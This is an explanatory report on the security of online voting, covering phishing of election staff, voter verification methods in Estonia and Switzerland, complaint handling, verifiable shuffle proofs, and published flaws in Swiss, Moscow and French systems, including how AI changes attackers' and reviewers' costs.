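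In January 2025, CSE thought it likely that attackers would use generative AI to deceive election bodies within the next two years, though it had not yet seen them do so. Route Fifty's *Hackers are already laying groundwork to disrupt the 2026 midterms, research says* (2026) reports a later warning from the security company Check Point that attackers were more likely to target accounts and services around the 2026 US elections than voting machines. Check Point counted thousands of new web addresses containing "election" or "vote", but cautioned that this alone did not prove bad intent.

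Nobody seems to have published a phishing trial on election staff. The nearest equivalent is *Large Language Model Lateral Spear Phishing* (2024), an 11-month study at a university with a workforce of about 9,000. In lateral phishing, the message appears to come from inside the organisation. According to Czybik and colleagues' summary of this kind of research, AI-written messages can work as well as human-written ones.

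As a rough calculation, suppose 20 employees of a small election office each receive one email and click independently, at the rates in the study of 7,741 people. The chance that at least one clicks is about 55% for a generic email, 88% for one personalised by AI and over 99% for one personalised by a human. A patient attacker could already research 20 people by hand, so AI helps little in attacking a single office. It helps much more in attacking hundreds at once, such as those of the more than 200 Ontario municipalities that offered online voting in 2022, each running its own election.

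Training cannot bring the chance of a click close to zero, so offices need systems in which one click does little damage. Simply Voting requires a temporary code as well as a password for administrator accounts. This stops an attacker who has only the password, but one with a convincing fake login page can collect the code too. A physical security key that works only with the genuine site is stronger. Requiring two employees to approve each replacement credential would also help, but would slow service. Small American offices may have to arrange such protections without federal help, because the administration's 2027 budget proposal would end CISA's election security programme, according to Route Fifty.

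### Notices and second chances to vote

An election authority can also notify voters when a vote is recorded in their name. Klassen and colleagues suggest writing to everyone recorded as having voted, thanking them and asking them to get in touch if they didn't vote. Many recipients would ignore the letter, but a few replies would be enough to reveal a large fraud. If impostors cast 500 votes and only 5% of the real voters complained, officials would still have 25 reports.

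A letter that arrives after the count can expose a fraud but not prevent it. A notice sent during the voting period gives the voter time to act, provided it goes to an address or phone number the impostor cannot change. Attackers can also use AI to forge notices, so a genuine one should direct people to a phone number they can look up themselves.

Campaigns may also notice false votes. Simply Voting offers municipalities an optional feature that shows candidates which people on their voter list have already voted. A volunteer who phones a supporter to remind them to vote might discover that the system already has a ballot in the supporter's name. This check is haphazard, and it requires telling candidates who has voted.

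Notices are most useful when the voter can still replace the false vote. In Estonia, a later online vote replaces an earlier one. This rule mainly protects voters from coercion, but it also helps a voter who discovers an impostor. However, someone who has stolen a card and its PIN codes can vote again too, and only the last online vote counts. The real voter can prevent this by casting a paper ballot, which overrides any online vote, because an impostor would have to face a clerk to do the same.

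Estonia can replace a vote because it keeps the voter's name attached until the count, whereas Simply Voting cannot because it stores ballots without names from the start. Voters in 154 Ontario municipalities also had no option to vote on paper.

### Credentials that survive cheap imitation

Keys held in hardware are the best available credential because AI doesn't help an impostor imitate them. An election authority that depends on them also needs a second kind of credential from a different manufacturer, and enough polling stations for everyone whose card might suddenly stop working. When researchers found a security flaw in Estonia's ID cards in 2017, the country already had Mobile-ID as an alternative, but most affected cardholders would still have needed to sign up for it.

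Codes sent by post are also fairly hard to imitate, as long as the voter list is accurate and the full set of codes stays secret. They are a reasonable choice when the electorate is small and can also vote on paper, which is closer to the Swiss trials than to a fully online election in Ontario. Birth dates, emailed signatures and selfies can add a little protection to another credential, but none of them should be enough to cast a vote.

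Klassen and colleagues see no clear way for Ontario to get a strong credential soon, since its municipalities know little more about voters than their names, addresses and birth dates. Until that changes, municipalities could issue online credentials only to people who register for them, notify voters while there is still time to respond, and bring back a paper ballot that overrides the online one. To allow overriding, vendors would also have to keep votes linked to names until the polls close and protect that link from intruders.

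## Checks voters make on their own ballots

A notice that someone's vote was recorded doesn't show which candidate the vote was for. If a voter's own laptop had changed the vote, the notice wouldn't make the voter suspicious, because they did vote. To catch the change, the voter has to check what reached the server using something the laptop doesn't control. Online voting systems use another device, a sheet of paper or a public list for this.

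### Checking with a second device

Estonia added a second-device check in 2013, two years after proof-of-concept malware that could change votes came to light. The check uses the random number that the voting application mixes into each vote. Baloglu, Bursuc and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Solutions for Estonian E-Voting*, describe how it works:

1. The computer sends the encrypted and signed vote to the collecting server, which stores it and sends back a reference number.
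2. The computer displays a QR code that contains the reference number and the random number.
3. The voter scans the QR code with a phone. The phone fetches the stored vote from the server and confirms that it carries the voter's signature and a signed confirmation from the separate registration service.
4. The phone has no key to decrypt the vote. Instead it encrypts each candidate's number in turn, with the same random number, until one result is identical to the stored vote. It then displays that candidate.

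If the computer changed the vote, the phone displays a candidate the voter did not choose. To hide the change, an attacker has to control the phone as well as the computer. Suppose malware has infected 1% of voters' computers and, independently, 1% of their phones. It would then control both devices of one voter in 10,000, or about 31 of the 312,181 people who voted online in Estonia in 2023. The true number would be higher, because many people link their phone and computer through the same accounts, so an infection on one makes an infection on the other more likely.

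An attacker inside the election's own systems is a separate danger. Baloglu and colleagues found that no version of the Estonian system they examined could guarantee verifiability if both the server that collects votes and the registration service were corrupt.

According to InternetUA, voters in the 2027 election will be able to check a vote up to three times within 15 minutes of casting it. Under the plan for phone voting, which the Supreme Court has since struck down, people who owned only a phone would have had no second device for this check.

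### Comparing return codes

To check their ballots, Swiss voters need only the sheet they receive by post, which lists a different random code beside every possible answer. After a voter submits an encrypted vote, the servers calculate a code from it without decrypting it and send the code back to the voter.

Suppose a voter's sheet has 4817 beside Yes and 9052 beside No. If malware on the voter's computer changes a Yes vote to No, the servers return 9052 and the voter knows that something is wrong. The malware can't look up the code for Yes because it has no access to the sheet, and a guess at the four-digit code has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being right. If the codes match, the voter enters a confirmation code from the sheet, which makes the vote final. If they don't, the voter can stop and vote on paper.

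For a changed vote to pass the voter's check, an attacker must control the voter's device and know the codes. The codes could leak from the computers that generate them or from the printer. An attacker could also try to work them out on the servers, but the Swiss system divides that calculation among four groups of machines, so the attempt fails if even one group is uncompromised.

The voter's device also displays the instructions, so an infected device could leave out the comparison step or describe it wrongly. Instructions printed on the sheet protect against this if voters trust them over the screen.

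### Opening a test ballot

Cast-or-challenge lets voters spot-check whether the voting device encrypted their choice correctly. The device encrypts the choice and displays a short fingerprint of the result, so it can't substitute another version later. The voter decides whether to cast the ballot or challenge it only after the fingerprint appears. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* (2026) explains that if the voter challenges, the system must reveal the cryptographic keys that connect the ballot to the selection. The voter recalculates the result on another device, discards the opened ballot and starts again with a new one. Helios, an open-source system that universities and academic societies use for their own elections, works this way.

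A device that changes votes risks exposure each time, because the voter may challenge that ballot. To avoid this risk, an attacker must either control both the voting device and the device that does the recalculation, or predict when the voter will challenge, which is easy if the voter never does.

The voter has to discard the opened ballot because the revealed keys would prove to anyone else how it was marked. Voters can therefore run this check only on ballots that won't count. The 21 signatories of Princeton CITP's January 2026 statement call this highly counterintuitive for most voters. *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting* adds that the average voter will almost certainly not understand such a mechanism, and that this confusion may itself reduce trust in the result.

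### Looking up a tracking number

Some systems give voters a tracking number so they can find their ballot in a public list. If the list contains only encrypted ballots, the voter can confirm that the ballot arrived and that nobody replaced it afterwards. The voter can't tell whether the device encrypted the wrong choice, so an attacker who controls only the voting device can change the vote and this check will still pass.

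Other designs publish the tracking numbers after the count, next to the decrypted votes. This is the easiest check to understand, since a voter looks up a number and reads a candidate's name. It can reveal a change made anywhere between the voter's device and the final list. To hide a change, an attacker would have to direct the voter to the tracking number of somebody else who made the same choice, or control the device the voter uses to read the list. Reading the list on a friend's phone or a library computer guards against the second method.

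But anyone who knows a voter's number can also read the vote. An academic design called Selene reduces this problem by telling voters their numbers only after the list is public. A voter under pressure can then pick a stranger's ballot that has the demanded vote and claim its number as their own.

### What a voter can prove to a bully or a buyer

Any evidence that shows a voter how their ballot was recorded may also show it to someone standing next to them. In Estonia, a person pressuring the voter could scan the QR code too. The time limit on checking is partly a defence against this, because once the code expires, the voter can vote again without that person knowing.

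Estonia let voters check any vote they had cast, even if they had since replaced it. Baloglu and colleagues explain that this protects coerced voters who can't wait for the verification code to expire before they vote again. The coercer can still use the code to check the vote he demanded, and his phone doesn't show that a later vote has replaced it.

The same feature made the check less useful to honest voters. In *Individual Verifiability and Revoting in the Estonian Internet Voting System*, Pereira (2022) showed that an infected voting application could defeat the check without compromising the phone or any server. The phone confirmed that a particular vote was in the electronic ballot box, but not that officials would count it. If the application obtained a second signature from the voter, it could submit a different vote last while the phone confirmed the vote the voter wanted. Pereira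 studied the version Estonia used in its 2017 municipal elections and in both national votes of 2019.

This attack was worse than the two that researchers demonstrated in 2014, because it didn't require infecting a second device or waiting until the checking period ended. A large fraud would still leave a suspicious number of replacement votes.

Baloglu and colleagues then examined the protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches a formal description of a protocol for ways to break it. They rediscovered Pereira's flaw and found that it could arise even if voters could check only their last vote. They also found a related flaw, in which an earlier vote could be counted in place of a later one. They judged Pereira's proposed remedies insufficient and not yet ready to deploy. Their solution numbers each voting attempt and records when it began. A voter who had voted once would notice if the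 phone showed a second attempt, and auditors could reject votes from attempts that had already ended.

Flaws of this kind lie in the logic of the system, so they can exist even if every program works as intended. Finding them used to take a handful of specialists. Tamarin automates the search, but someone must first translate the system into Tamarin's formal language, and Baloglu and colleagues say nobody had previously done this in detail for Estonia's system. AI could speed up that translation for both attackers and election authorities. If the authorities search before attackers do, they have more to gain, because they can repair the design before an election.

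Revoting must also stay hidden to protect voters. A paper by Tarvo Treier in *Electronic Voting* (2026), the proceedings of an October 2025 conference in France, identifies the transaction logs of Estonia's national ID system as a threat to this protection. If a log records each use of an ID card, a coercer who makes the voter open it may see that the voter used the card again. Voters who live far from a polling station can't rely on a paper ballot either.

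Lueks, Querejeta-Azurmendi and Troncoso (2020) note in *VOTEAGAIN* that earlier coercion-resistant systems either needed heavy computation to count votes or required voters to store secret keys and lie convincingly to the people threatening them. Their design protects voters by letting them vote again, and it adds dummy ballots to the record so that a coercer can't tell from it whether someone has done so.

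Switzerland accepts a greater risk of vote buying, because voters can't replace an online vote once they have confirmed it, and anyone who holds a voter's sheet and sees the return code can tell how that person voted. Swiss voters already face a similar risk with postal ballots, which they fill in at home. But a foreign buyer can't easily collect thousands of paper sheets, while software could collect digital proofs from anywhere, and the Princeton CITP signatories fear this kind of automated vote buying. It would need little AI, since an ordinary program can verify a proof and release a payment, though AI would make it cheaper to find and persuade sellers.

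### How many voters have to check

Even a perfect check catches nothing if nobody uses it. Let v be the share of voters who check, r the share of those who notice a wrong vote and report it, and k the number of votes an attacker changes. The chance that a given changed vote leads to a report is v × r, so the chance that it doesn't is 1 − vr. The chance that all k changed votes go unreported is (1 − vr)^k, which gives:

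Chance of at least one report = 1 − (1 − vr)^k

Estonian voters have checked roughly one online vote in twenty in past elections, so 5% is a reasonable value for v. The reporting rate is harder to know. At some American polling places, voters choose on a touchscreen and receive a printed ballot. In Princeton CITP's *Mobile Voting Project's vote-by-smartphone has real security gaps*, the Princeton computer scientist Appel cites evidence that 93% of these voters don't look at the paper carefully enough to notice a changed vote. At most 7% would therefore notice and report one, even though the check takes a few seconds and needs no other device.

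| Assumed behaviour | 20 votes changed | 100 votes changed | 500 votes changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% check and half of them report | 10% | 39% | 92% |
| 5% check and half of them report | 40% | 92% | Over 99.9% |
| 7% notice and all of them report | 77% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

In a paper in *Electronic Voting*, Adida, Caron and colleagues describe scientific opinion as divided on how well people check printed ballots. They say that a system must at least encourage voters to check and give them something to do about a misprint. The 7% may therefore be too low for a well-designed polling station, but it is probably too high for an online check that requires a second device. Return codes could do much better, because comparing them is part of voting and the voter already has the sheet. If half of voters compared their codes properly and half of those reported a mismatch, 20 changed votes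 would be enough to give a more than 99% chance of at least one report.

At the middle row's rates, a large fraud would almost certainly cause complaints. If malware had changed 1% of Estonia's online votes in 2023, or about 3,100 votes, officials could have expected around 78 reports. Local elections are much less safe. An attacker can overturn a 100-vote lead by switching 51 votes, and the chance of at least one report would be 73%. Many of Ontario's municipal races in 2022 were that close.

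The formula assumes that voters whose votes are changed are as likely to check as other voters. If the attacker can avoid people who are likely to check, the real chance of a report is lower, perhaps much lower. Checkers are probably younger and more comfortable with technology than other voters, and an attacker with malware on a voter's computer may be able to learn a good deal about its owner. An election authority could limit this problem by inviting a random sample of voters to check, since the attacker wouldn't know which voters it had invited.

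### Complaints that officials can't settle

Officials may not act on a single report. With 100 changed votes and the same 5% and 50% rates, they could expect two or three reports. If they investigated only after receiving five, the chance of an investigation would be about 11%, compared with 92% if one report were enough.

Election officials can't treat every complaint as evidence of fraud, because honest voters make mistakes. Suppose 5% of Estonia's online voters in 2023 checked their votes, and one checker in a thousand wrongly reported a mismatch after picking the wrong name or misreading the screen. Officials would receive about 16 complaints even if there were no fraud, so they could easily overlook two or three complaints caused by real fraud.

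The Estonian server sends the voter's computer a signed confirmation from the registration service, so a voter whose ballot later vanished would have evidence that the system had accepted it. A voter whose choice was changed would have no comparable evidence. A voter who says "I chose Smith and the phone shows Jones" may be a victim of malware, mistaken or lying.

Voters who notice that their ballot was changed can correct it without having to prove anything. Estonians can vote again, and Swiss voters can withhold the confirmation code. But most voters whose ballots were changed never check, and officials can't identify them.

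Officials would then have to decide whether to stop or annul the online vote based on a few unproven complaints. The Princeton CITP signatories argue that officials couldn't reasonably do so. If, say, 20 complaints were enough to cancel an election, 20 dishonest people could cancel one. A higher limit would let small frauds go uncorrected.

AI makes the problem worse because false complaints take much less work to produce. Someone who could once write a few believable complaints in an evening can now use AI to produce thousands, each in a different style and with a forged screenshot of a phone displaying the wrong candidate. The formula measures the chance that a true report reaches officials but doesn't account for whether they recognise it among false ones.

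Officials can make it somewhat harder to file false complaints in bulk. Estonia could require people to sign complaints with their ID card, so that one person couldn't pose as thousands. Officials could also ask to examine the complainant's computer and phone. Malware may delete itself, so a clean device wouldn't prove that the complaint was false, but finding the same malware on several devices would be strong evidence of an attack. The signatories conclude that the verification in all known systems adds no useful security. That conclusion is too sweeping for a large attack in a country that requires signed complaints and has the staff to examine devices, but it fits a small American county that receives 30 emailed complaints two days before polls close.

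### VoteSecure and its critics

These problems remain unsolved in VoteSecure, a new American design. Free & Fair spent 16 months developing it with two other specialist companies. Kiniry and Zimmerman, who work for Free & Fair, compare it to a car's engine because a vendor still has to build the rest of the voting system, including the apps, identity checks and servers.

VoteSecure lets a voter use a second device to see which choices the encrypted ballot contains before casting it. If the choices are right, the voter can cast that same ballot, then use a tracking code to find it in encrypted form in a public record. Under cast-or-challenge, by contrast, the voter must discard any ballot they have opened. In Estonia's system, the voter checks after the vote is in the ballot box.

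Appel criticised the design in December 2025, arguing that few voters would carry out the check, officials would have no way to resolve complaints, and malware could corrupt the checking app along with the voting app. According to Appel, Free & Fair's own threat analysis describes both disputes and hacked phones as "out of scope". He also found no explanation of how voters could check a ballot without being able to prove their vote to someone else.

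The other signatories supported him on that last point a month later. Because voters can cast a ballot after checking it, and can check it on a computer they control, they could keep the information that proves their choice and sell it. The signatories also cited a flaw, called a clash, that Vanessa Teague and Olivier Pereira had found. In a clash, two voters who made the same choice both end up checking the same ballot, so an attacker can replace the second ballot without either voter noticing.

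Bradley Tusk, whose foundation paid for the work, answered Appel in an NPR interview. Tusk said that voters could enter a code on another device and see a PDF of their ballot, that each jurisdiction would want its own way of handling disputes, and that malware was a risk of any online activity, just as things go wrong at polling places. Appel replied that offering a check doesn't make people use it, and that jurisdictions can't choose a method for settling disputes when no known method works. He also said that polling-place failures are usually local and recoverable, unlike invisible changes to online votes.

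Appel's argument about disputes is stronger than Tusk's. Tusk has a point that a voluntary check, though imperfect, would be an improvement for the many overseas voters who already return ballots by email with no check at all. That is a reason to replace email ballots, but not to extend online voting to millions of people who can vote on paper.

In the developers' reply, Kiniry and Zimmerman wrote that they shared many of the critics' goals but differed in "assumptions about what is achievable—and meaningful—in unsupervised voting environments". The signatories read this as an admission that all the criticisms were accurate, and Free Speech For People told the public that the developers had conceded unresolved weaknesses. The quoted words don't go that far, but they do suggest that the developers see some of these problems as limits of voting from home that no design can remove.

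In a later article, Kiniry and Zimmerman say that the checks are voluntary and protect an election only if voters do them. They leave it to the vendor to keep the checking app independent, plan for infected devices, and decide how officials should investigate a failed check. They also report that outside researchers found three issues in VoteSecure's first releases, that versions 1.1 and 1.1.1 fixed them, and that nobody has used VoteSecure in a public election.

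Free & Fair's *Rigorous Digital Engineering for Secure Voting Systems* makes a stronger claim, promising that cryptographic proofs and public audits will prevent undetected changes to the outcome even if the surrounding software is compromised. That promise holds only if enough voters check their ballots on a device that an attacker doesn't control. Haines and Rose (2026), in *Verified but Not Secure*, make a similar point about verifiable voting systems in general. They write that even when the audited core has the properties its designers promise, the deployed system around it sometimes lacks them.

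### Which checks AI weakens

Return codes depend most on keeping the voter's printed code sheet physically separate from the voter's computer. AI can help an attacker write better malware for the computer, but the malware still can't read the sheet. The attacker would have to attack the printer or the election servers instead. AI does make those intrusions easier, but authorities can monitor those few places far more closely than they can monitor voters' homes.

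A check on a second device also relies on physical separation, though less securely, because both devices are online. AI makes malware easier to write, but the attacker still has to infect both of the devices that one voter uses. The same is true of cast-or-challenge and of tracking numbers published beside the votes. If the voting app and the checking app run on one phone, there is no physical separation, and the voter is protected only by the skill needed to write malware that can fool both apps.

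The skill needed to find protocol flaws also gave some protection against attackers. Flaws such as the one Pereira found can remain in a system for several elections because few people know how to look for them, and separating the devices doesn't help if the check verifies the wrong thing. Election authorities should therefore have their protocols formally analysed again after every significant change, using both AI tools and specialists.

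AI has weakened complaint handling the most, because that process relied on false complaints taking time to write. Authorities therefore need to decide before voting starts how many signed complaints will trigger an examination of devices, and what evidence would justify closing the online vote.

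## Proofs of the count that anyone can check

Voters can check that their own ballots reached the electronic ballot box, but they can't follow those ballots through the count. An online election instead relies on mathematical proofs that the count is correct, which outsiders can check without learning how anyone voted.

### A count with three ballots

Suppose Anna and Carla vote Yes and Ben votes No. Their devices encrypt the votes with ElGamal, a public-key method common in online voting. This example uses tiny numbers to make the calculations easy to follow. All arithmetic wraps around at 23, so 24 becomes 1. Yes is represented by 2 and No by 3. The trustees' private key is 3, and the public key is 2³, or 8.

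To encrypt a vote, the device picks a random number r and sends two numbers, 2^r and the vote multiplied by 8^r. Anyone with the private key can recover the vote by dividing the second number by the cube of the first.

| Voter | Vote | Encrypted ballot | Same ballot after the shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Yes (2) | 2, 16 | 18, 3 |
| Ben | No (3) | 4, 8 | 8, 18 |
| Carla | Yes (2) | 16, 4 | 13, 1 |

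Anna and Carla made the same choice, but their encrypted ballots look different because their devices picked different random numbers. Officials can therefore give outsiders the list of encrypted ballots, even with names attached, and nobody without the key can read the votes.

Before decrypting anything, officials must separate the ballots from the names. A server called a mixer multiplies the first number in each pair by 2^s and the second by 8^s, where s is a new random number for each ballot. Both numbers change, but the pair still decrypts to the same vote. The mixer then puts the ballots in a random order, say Carla's, Anna's, Ben's. Only the mixer has the information linking each ballot to its voter. Elections normally use several mixers in a row, so the link stays hidden if at least one mixer's order stays secret.

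A dishonest mixer could replace Anna's ballot with a No, so it has to prove that it didn't. In a simple version of a verifiable shuffle, the mixer also makes a spare shuffled list from the original. An auditor tosses a coin to decide whether the mixer must reveal how the original became the spare list or how the spare list became the final one. Either answer alone keeps the voters' identities hidden. If the final list contains a replaced ballot, the mixer can't answer both questions truthfully, so the auditor catches it at least half the time. After 20 rounds, each with a new spare list, a cheating mixer has about a one-in-a-million chance of going undetected.

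Voting systems use faster proofs based on the same idea of an unpredictable challenge. The challenge comes from a hash instead of a coin. This hash is a fingerprint calculated from the data the mixer has already committed to, so anyone can check the proof later without having been present. A cheat could also try repeatedly in private, so designers make the chance of any one attempt succeeding far smaller than one in a million.

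The trustees then decrypt the shuffled ballots. For the ballot (13, 1), 13 cubed is 12, and 1 divided by 12 is 2, which means Yes, because 2 × 12 is 24, which becomes 1. The trustees also publish a proof of correct decryption, which shows that the same secret power turned 13 into 12 and 2 into the public key, 8, without revealing that the power is 3. The other two ballots decrypt to 2 and 3, so Yes wins by two votes to one.

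Outsiders check all of this with verifier software, which should come from people who did not help build the voting system. Otherwise the verifier and the voting system may contain the same mistake.

### What a proof rests on

Producing a convincing proof of a false count takes either extraordinary luck or a calculation that nobody can carry out in practice. Better programming skills don't help with either. A sound proof therefore reduces the chance of undetected success for every attacker at once, however many capable attackers AI adds. But it rests on four things:

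- The mathematics. It must be infeasible to work out the private key from the public one. With the numbers above it takes seconds, but real keys are hundreds of digits long.
- Correct code. The software must carry out the proof exactly as its designers specified, and the specification must itself be right.
- An honest input list. If malware changed Anna's vote before encryption, or someone voted in Ben's name, the proof confirms a correct count of the wrong ballots.
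- Someone who runs the check, and whom officials will listen to if it fails. In the Swiss system of 2019, the list went to auditors, not the public, and the design assumed that at least one auditor was honest.

Expertise helps an attacker who looks for a mistake in the mathematics or the code, and the best-documented failures were mostly of this kind.

### The Swiss flaws of 2019

In 2018 Swiss Post proposed a system built by Scytl, the company behind iVote, for use by up to 100% of voters in participating cantons. Its proofs were supposed to guarantee a correct result even if all but one of the servers in each group were dishonest. Haines, Lewis and colleagues, in *How not to prove your election outcome*, describe several ways in which the proofs could pass although someone had manipulated votes. The main failures were:

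| What the proof should show | What failed | What it put at risk | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ballot matches the return codes | The hash left out part of the statement to be proved | Malware could turn a vote into nonsense while the voter received the right codes | Include all the relevant data in the hash |
| The mixers changed no votes | Nobody could check how the system chose certain set-up numbers | An insider with secret knowledge of those numbers could change votes | Generate the numbers by a public standard method |
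| Officials decrypted the votes correctly | The hash again left out part of the statement | A dishonest server could invalidate some votes | Include all the relevant data in the hash |

The shuffle flaw was the most dangerous, because a dishonest administrator or software supplier could have replaced valid votes with other valid votes. The decryption flaw would probably have left nonsense votes, so investigators might have noticed a problem even though the official audit would have passed. The researchers saw no evidence that anyone had planted the errors, but added that a saboteur would choose a flaw that looked like an accident.

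No canton used any version of the system in the May 2019 referendum or the federal elections that October. But four cantons had been using an earlier version since 2016 that contained one of the flaws. At least one of the flaws was also in the system that New South Wales was using for an election at the time. Scytl and its customers repaired most of the problems before the researchers published their paper.

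Scytl had a formal security proof for its system, and Haines and colleagues had no reason to think the proof contained a logical error. But the proof depended on the shuffle being sound, and the one Scytl built was not. The system already contained code for choosing the set-up numbers properly, but the program didn't use it, and as far as the researchers know, none of the official audits found this. The researchers found the same kind of mistake in several code libraries written by academics, so one company's carelessness doesn't explain it.

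### Moscow's weak encryption

Moscow's online voting system had no verifiable shuffle, and its encryption had a more basic flaw. The city let voters in three of its 45 districts vote online for the city parliament on 8 September 2019. That July, it published part of the code and offered up to two million roubles, about $30,000, to people who could break it.

Gaudry and Golovnev (2019) report in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* that the system's encryption keys were far too short. Using free software and an ordinary computer, they could calculate in minutes the private keys that were meant to stay secret for the 12 hours of voting. Anyone who could see the encrypted ballots could have read them and published running totals, which is illegal in Russia during voting.

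The developers made the keys four times as long, but the new version still leaked one yes-or-no fact about each encrypted vote. In a race between two leading candidates, that fact could be enough to tell which one the voter had chosen. The developers at first denied that this was a threat, but they corrected the public code two days before the election. Gaudry and Golovnev thought the final version was hard to break within a day but too weak to keep votes secret for longer.

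After voting ended, the city published the private key so that people could check the decryption, and a few hours later it cut off access to the encrypted ballots. Journalists at Meduza had saved a copy of the ballots and used the key to decrypt 9,810 of them. Once the key was public, secrecy depended entirely on the voting server having kept no record of who sent which ballot. With a verifiable shuffle and a proof of correct decryption, the city could have supported its result without releasing the key. The margin in one district was under 100 votes, and Meduza's statistics raised questions about the fairness of the election that the published data couldn't settle.

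### Misplaced and replaced ballots in France

French citizens abroad cast more than 524,000 online votes over the two rounds of the June 2022 parliamentary election. Voters received a receipt, which they could look up through a verification service run by independent researchers. *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol* (Debant and Hirschi, 2023) found that the receipt could mislead voters.

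The voting page didn't make sure the receipt belonged to the ballot the voter had sent. Someone who controlled the voting server or could alter its traffic could have dropped or replaced ballots while voters received receipts that passed the check. The system also failed to tie each ballot securely to the consulate where the voter was registered. French law requires results for each consulate, and some consulates received only five or six online votes, so misplaced ballots could have revealed how particular people voted. The proofs of the count would have passed in either case, because the list of ballots was wrong before the count began. The two researchers do not claim that anyone exploited the flaws.

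The ministry and its vendor, Voxaly Docaposte, used some of the proposed repairs in elections in June 2023. Each ballot's proof now includes the consulate, and the verification service checks that the ballot and consulate match. The voting page also displays a reference calculated by the voter's own device. Comparing this reference with the receipt is the only comparison that would expose a replaced ballot, but the page's instructions left it out. The instructions were to compare two references that the software had already compared.

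The French system derives from Belenios, an academic design that has a security proof and neither of these flaws. Belenios attaches a signature to each ballot. The French version dropped the signatures because the privacy regulator recommended that ballots be anonymous, and it put no other protection in their place. Debant and Hirschi trace part of the receipt problem to that change. A security proof for the original design is little evidence that a modified version is secure, even if there was a good reason for the change.

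### The 2026 review of Swiss Post's protocol

The redesigned system that Swiss cantons have used since 2023 gets much closer scrutiny. For the Federal Chancellery, Haenni, Koenig and Locher of Bern University of Applied Sciences examined the versions released between June and December 2025. In *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (2026), they report no significant security problems, but they were concerned about the number of inconsistencies and ambiguities that the new versions introduced.

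The reviewers recorded 27 new issues. By January 2026 Swiss Post had fixed three of them, scheduled 11 and answered 13, though the reviewers may not have been satisfied with the answers. Swiss Post had yet to make the changes planned for another 62 issues from their 2024 review.

The worst mistake was in the specification for encrypting data that passes between offline and online computers. It reused a value that must be different each time, which could have leaked information and made tampering harder to detect. The software didn't follow the faulty specification, and Swiss Post corrected it in October 2025. Haenni and colleagues were still alarmed that such a well-known error had been missed, and questioned the company's internal expertise and review process.

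They also criticised a new program that the printing company uses to decrypt the voting cards. A short script could do the job, but Swiss Post built the program on a large amount of outside software, any part of which an attacker might compromise. Every voter's codes are readable during decryption, so this is one of the worst places for unnecessary complexity.

Swiss Post has left most of the unresolved issues for a version with a completely redesigned protocol, planned for 2026 or 2027. The redesign should remove difficulties that Swiss Post can't easily fix in the present design, but reviewers will have to examine much of the system again, and a new protocol can contain new mistakes. For example, in *Breaking verifiability and vote privacy in CHVote*, Cortier, Debant and Gaudry report nine attacks or variants against a protocol that the Bern reviewers helped to design, two of them due to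 a bug in the reference software. The Bern reviewers recommend OpenCHVote, which builds on that protocol, as a model of cleaner code.

### Finding errors and ruling them out

AI makes mistakes of this kind easier to find, for attackers as well as reviewers. The incomplete hash in the Swiss system was a type of error that cryptographers had described seven years earlier, in a 2012 paper that used the voting system Helios as an example. The Swiss system contained the error even after official audits. A model trained on the literature could check every proof in every published voting system for such errors. AI should also be good at finding differences between a specification and its code, which made up many of the Bern findings.

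The evidence that AI can find deeper flaws comes from outside elections. Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Experts had examined that cryptography far more closely than any voting protocol. Similar models could very likely find errors in election systems that only a few teams have read.

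An attacker who finds a flaw in a proof usually still needs control of a mixer, the voting server or its traffic. The difficulty of the mathematics is therefore weakening as a protection faster than server security is. But verifiable elections are meant to be safe even if most of the servers are compromised, and a flawed proof removes that guarantee without any visible sign.

Machine-checked proofs can rule out some errors. A person, or now an AI model, writes a mathematical argument in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. The program accepts only valid steps, whoever or whatever wrote them. In 2023 Haines, Gore and Tiwari used this method to check the type of shuffle proof that Swiss Post uses, and they generated verifier software from the checked definitions. PEPR Cyber SVP's *SVP Jalon 4A* (2024), a progress report from a French research project, lists models of Swiss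 Post's whole protocol written for ProVerif, a tool that searches for attacks much as Tamarin does.

AI can reduce the specialist labour needed for such proofs, so election authorities could repeat them whenever the system changes. But a proof checker can't tell whether the formal description matches the real system. Scytl's proof assumed a sound shuffle, and the security proof for Belenios did not cover the French changes. Human reviewers should therefore spend less time on the steps of a proof and more on its assumptions, such as who runs each server and what the voter sees.

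If researchers discover a flaw in the proof method after an election, correcting the verifier can't make the old proofs reliable. Officials could shuffle and decrypt the stored ballots again with sound proofs, but only while they still have the ballots and enough parts of the private key. That would settle doubts about the count, but not about whether someone changed ballots before they were stored.

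### Ballots that someone decrypts later

Keeping encrypted ballots for a recheck puts their secrecy at risk, because the encryption may eventually be broken. A proof of the count only has to withstand attack until the result is final. If someone breaks the encryption in 2045, they can't change who won in 2026, but they may be able to read the votes. A 20-year-old voter may need secrecy for another 60 years, and a future government could be less tolerant than the present one.

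To link votes to people, an attacker needs a copy of the encrypted ballots with names or other identifying details. Insiders could copy Estonia's signed ballots before officials remove the signatures, and an eavesdropper could record ballots on their way to the server. Attackers would need neither method if a public list of the encrypted ballots included names. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned in a December 2026 advisory that adversaries were already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. The warning was about encrypted data in general, not ballots.

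Whether the latest findings affect elections depends on the encryption each system uses. The 2019 Swiss system used ElGamal with very large whole numbers, as in the three-ballot example. The current Swiss system very probably uses the same family of encryption, because the Bern review describes it as using the same kind of numbers and the same type of shuffle proof. Estonia uses ElGamal too. Some voting software runs ElGamal on elliptic curves, a different mathematical structure that allows shorter keys. A large enough quantum computer could break both forms, but nobody has built one.

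The new weaknesses are a separate matter because they may not require a quantum computer. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that the NSA did not specify which systems they affect. The chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, who had received a briefing, advised people to assume that anything using RSA (another widespread public-key method) or elliptic curves was affected. Tsai (2026) collects his remarks and other reactions in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*. If he is right, there is more reason to worry about voting systems that use elliptic curves than about the Swiss one. But the two kinds of ElGamal rest on closely related problems, and without details nobody outside the briefings can say whether either is safe.

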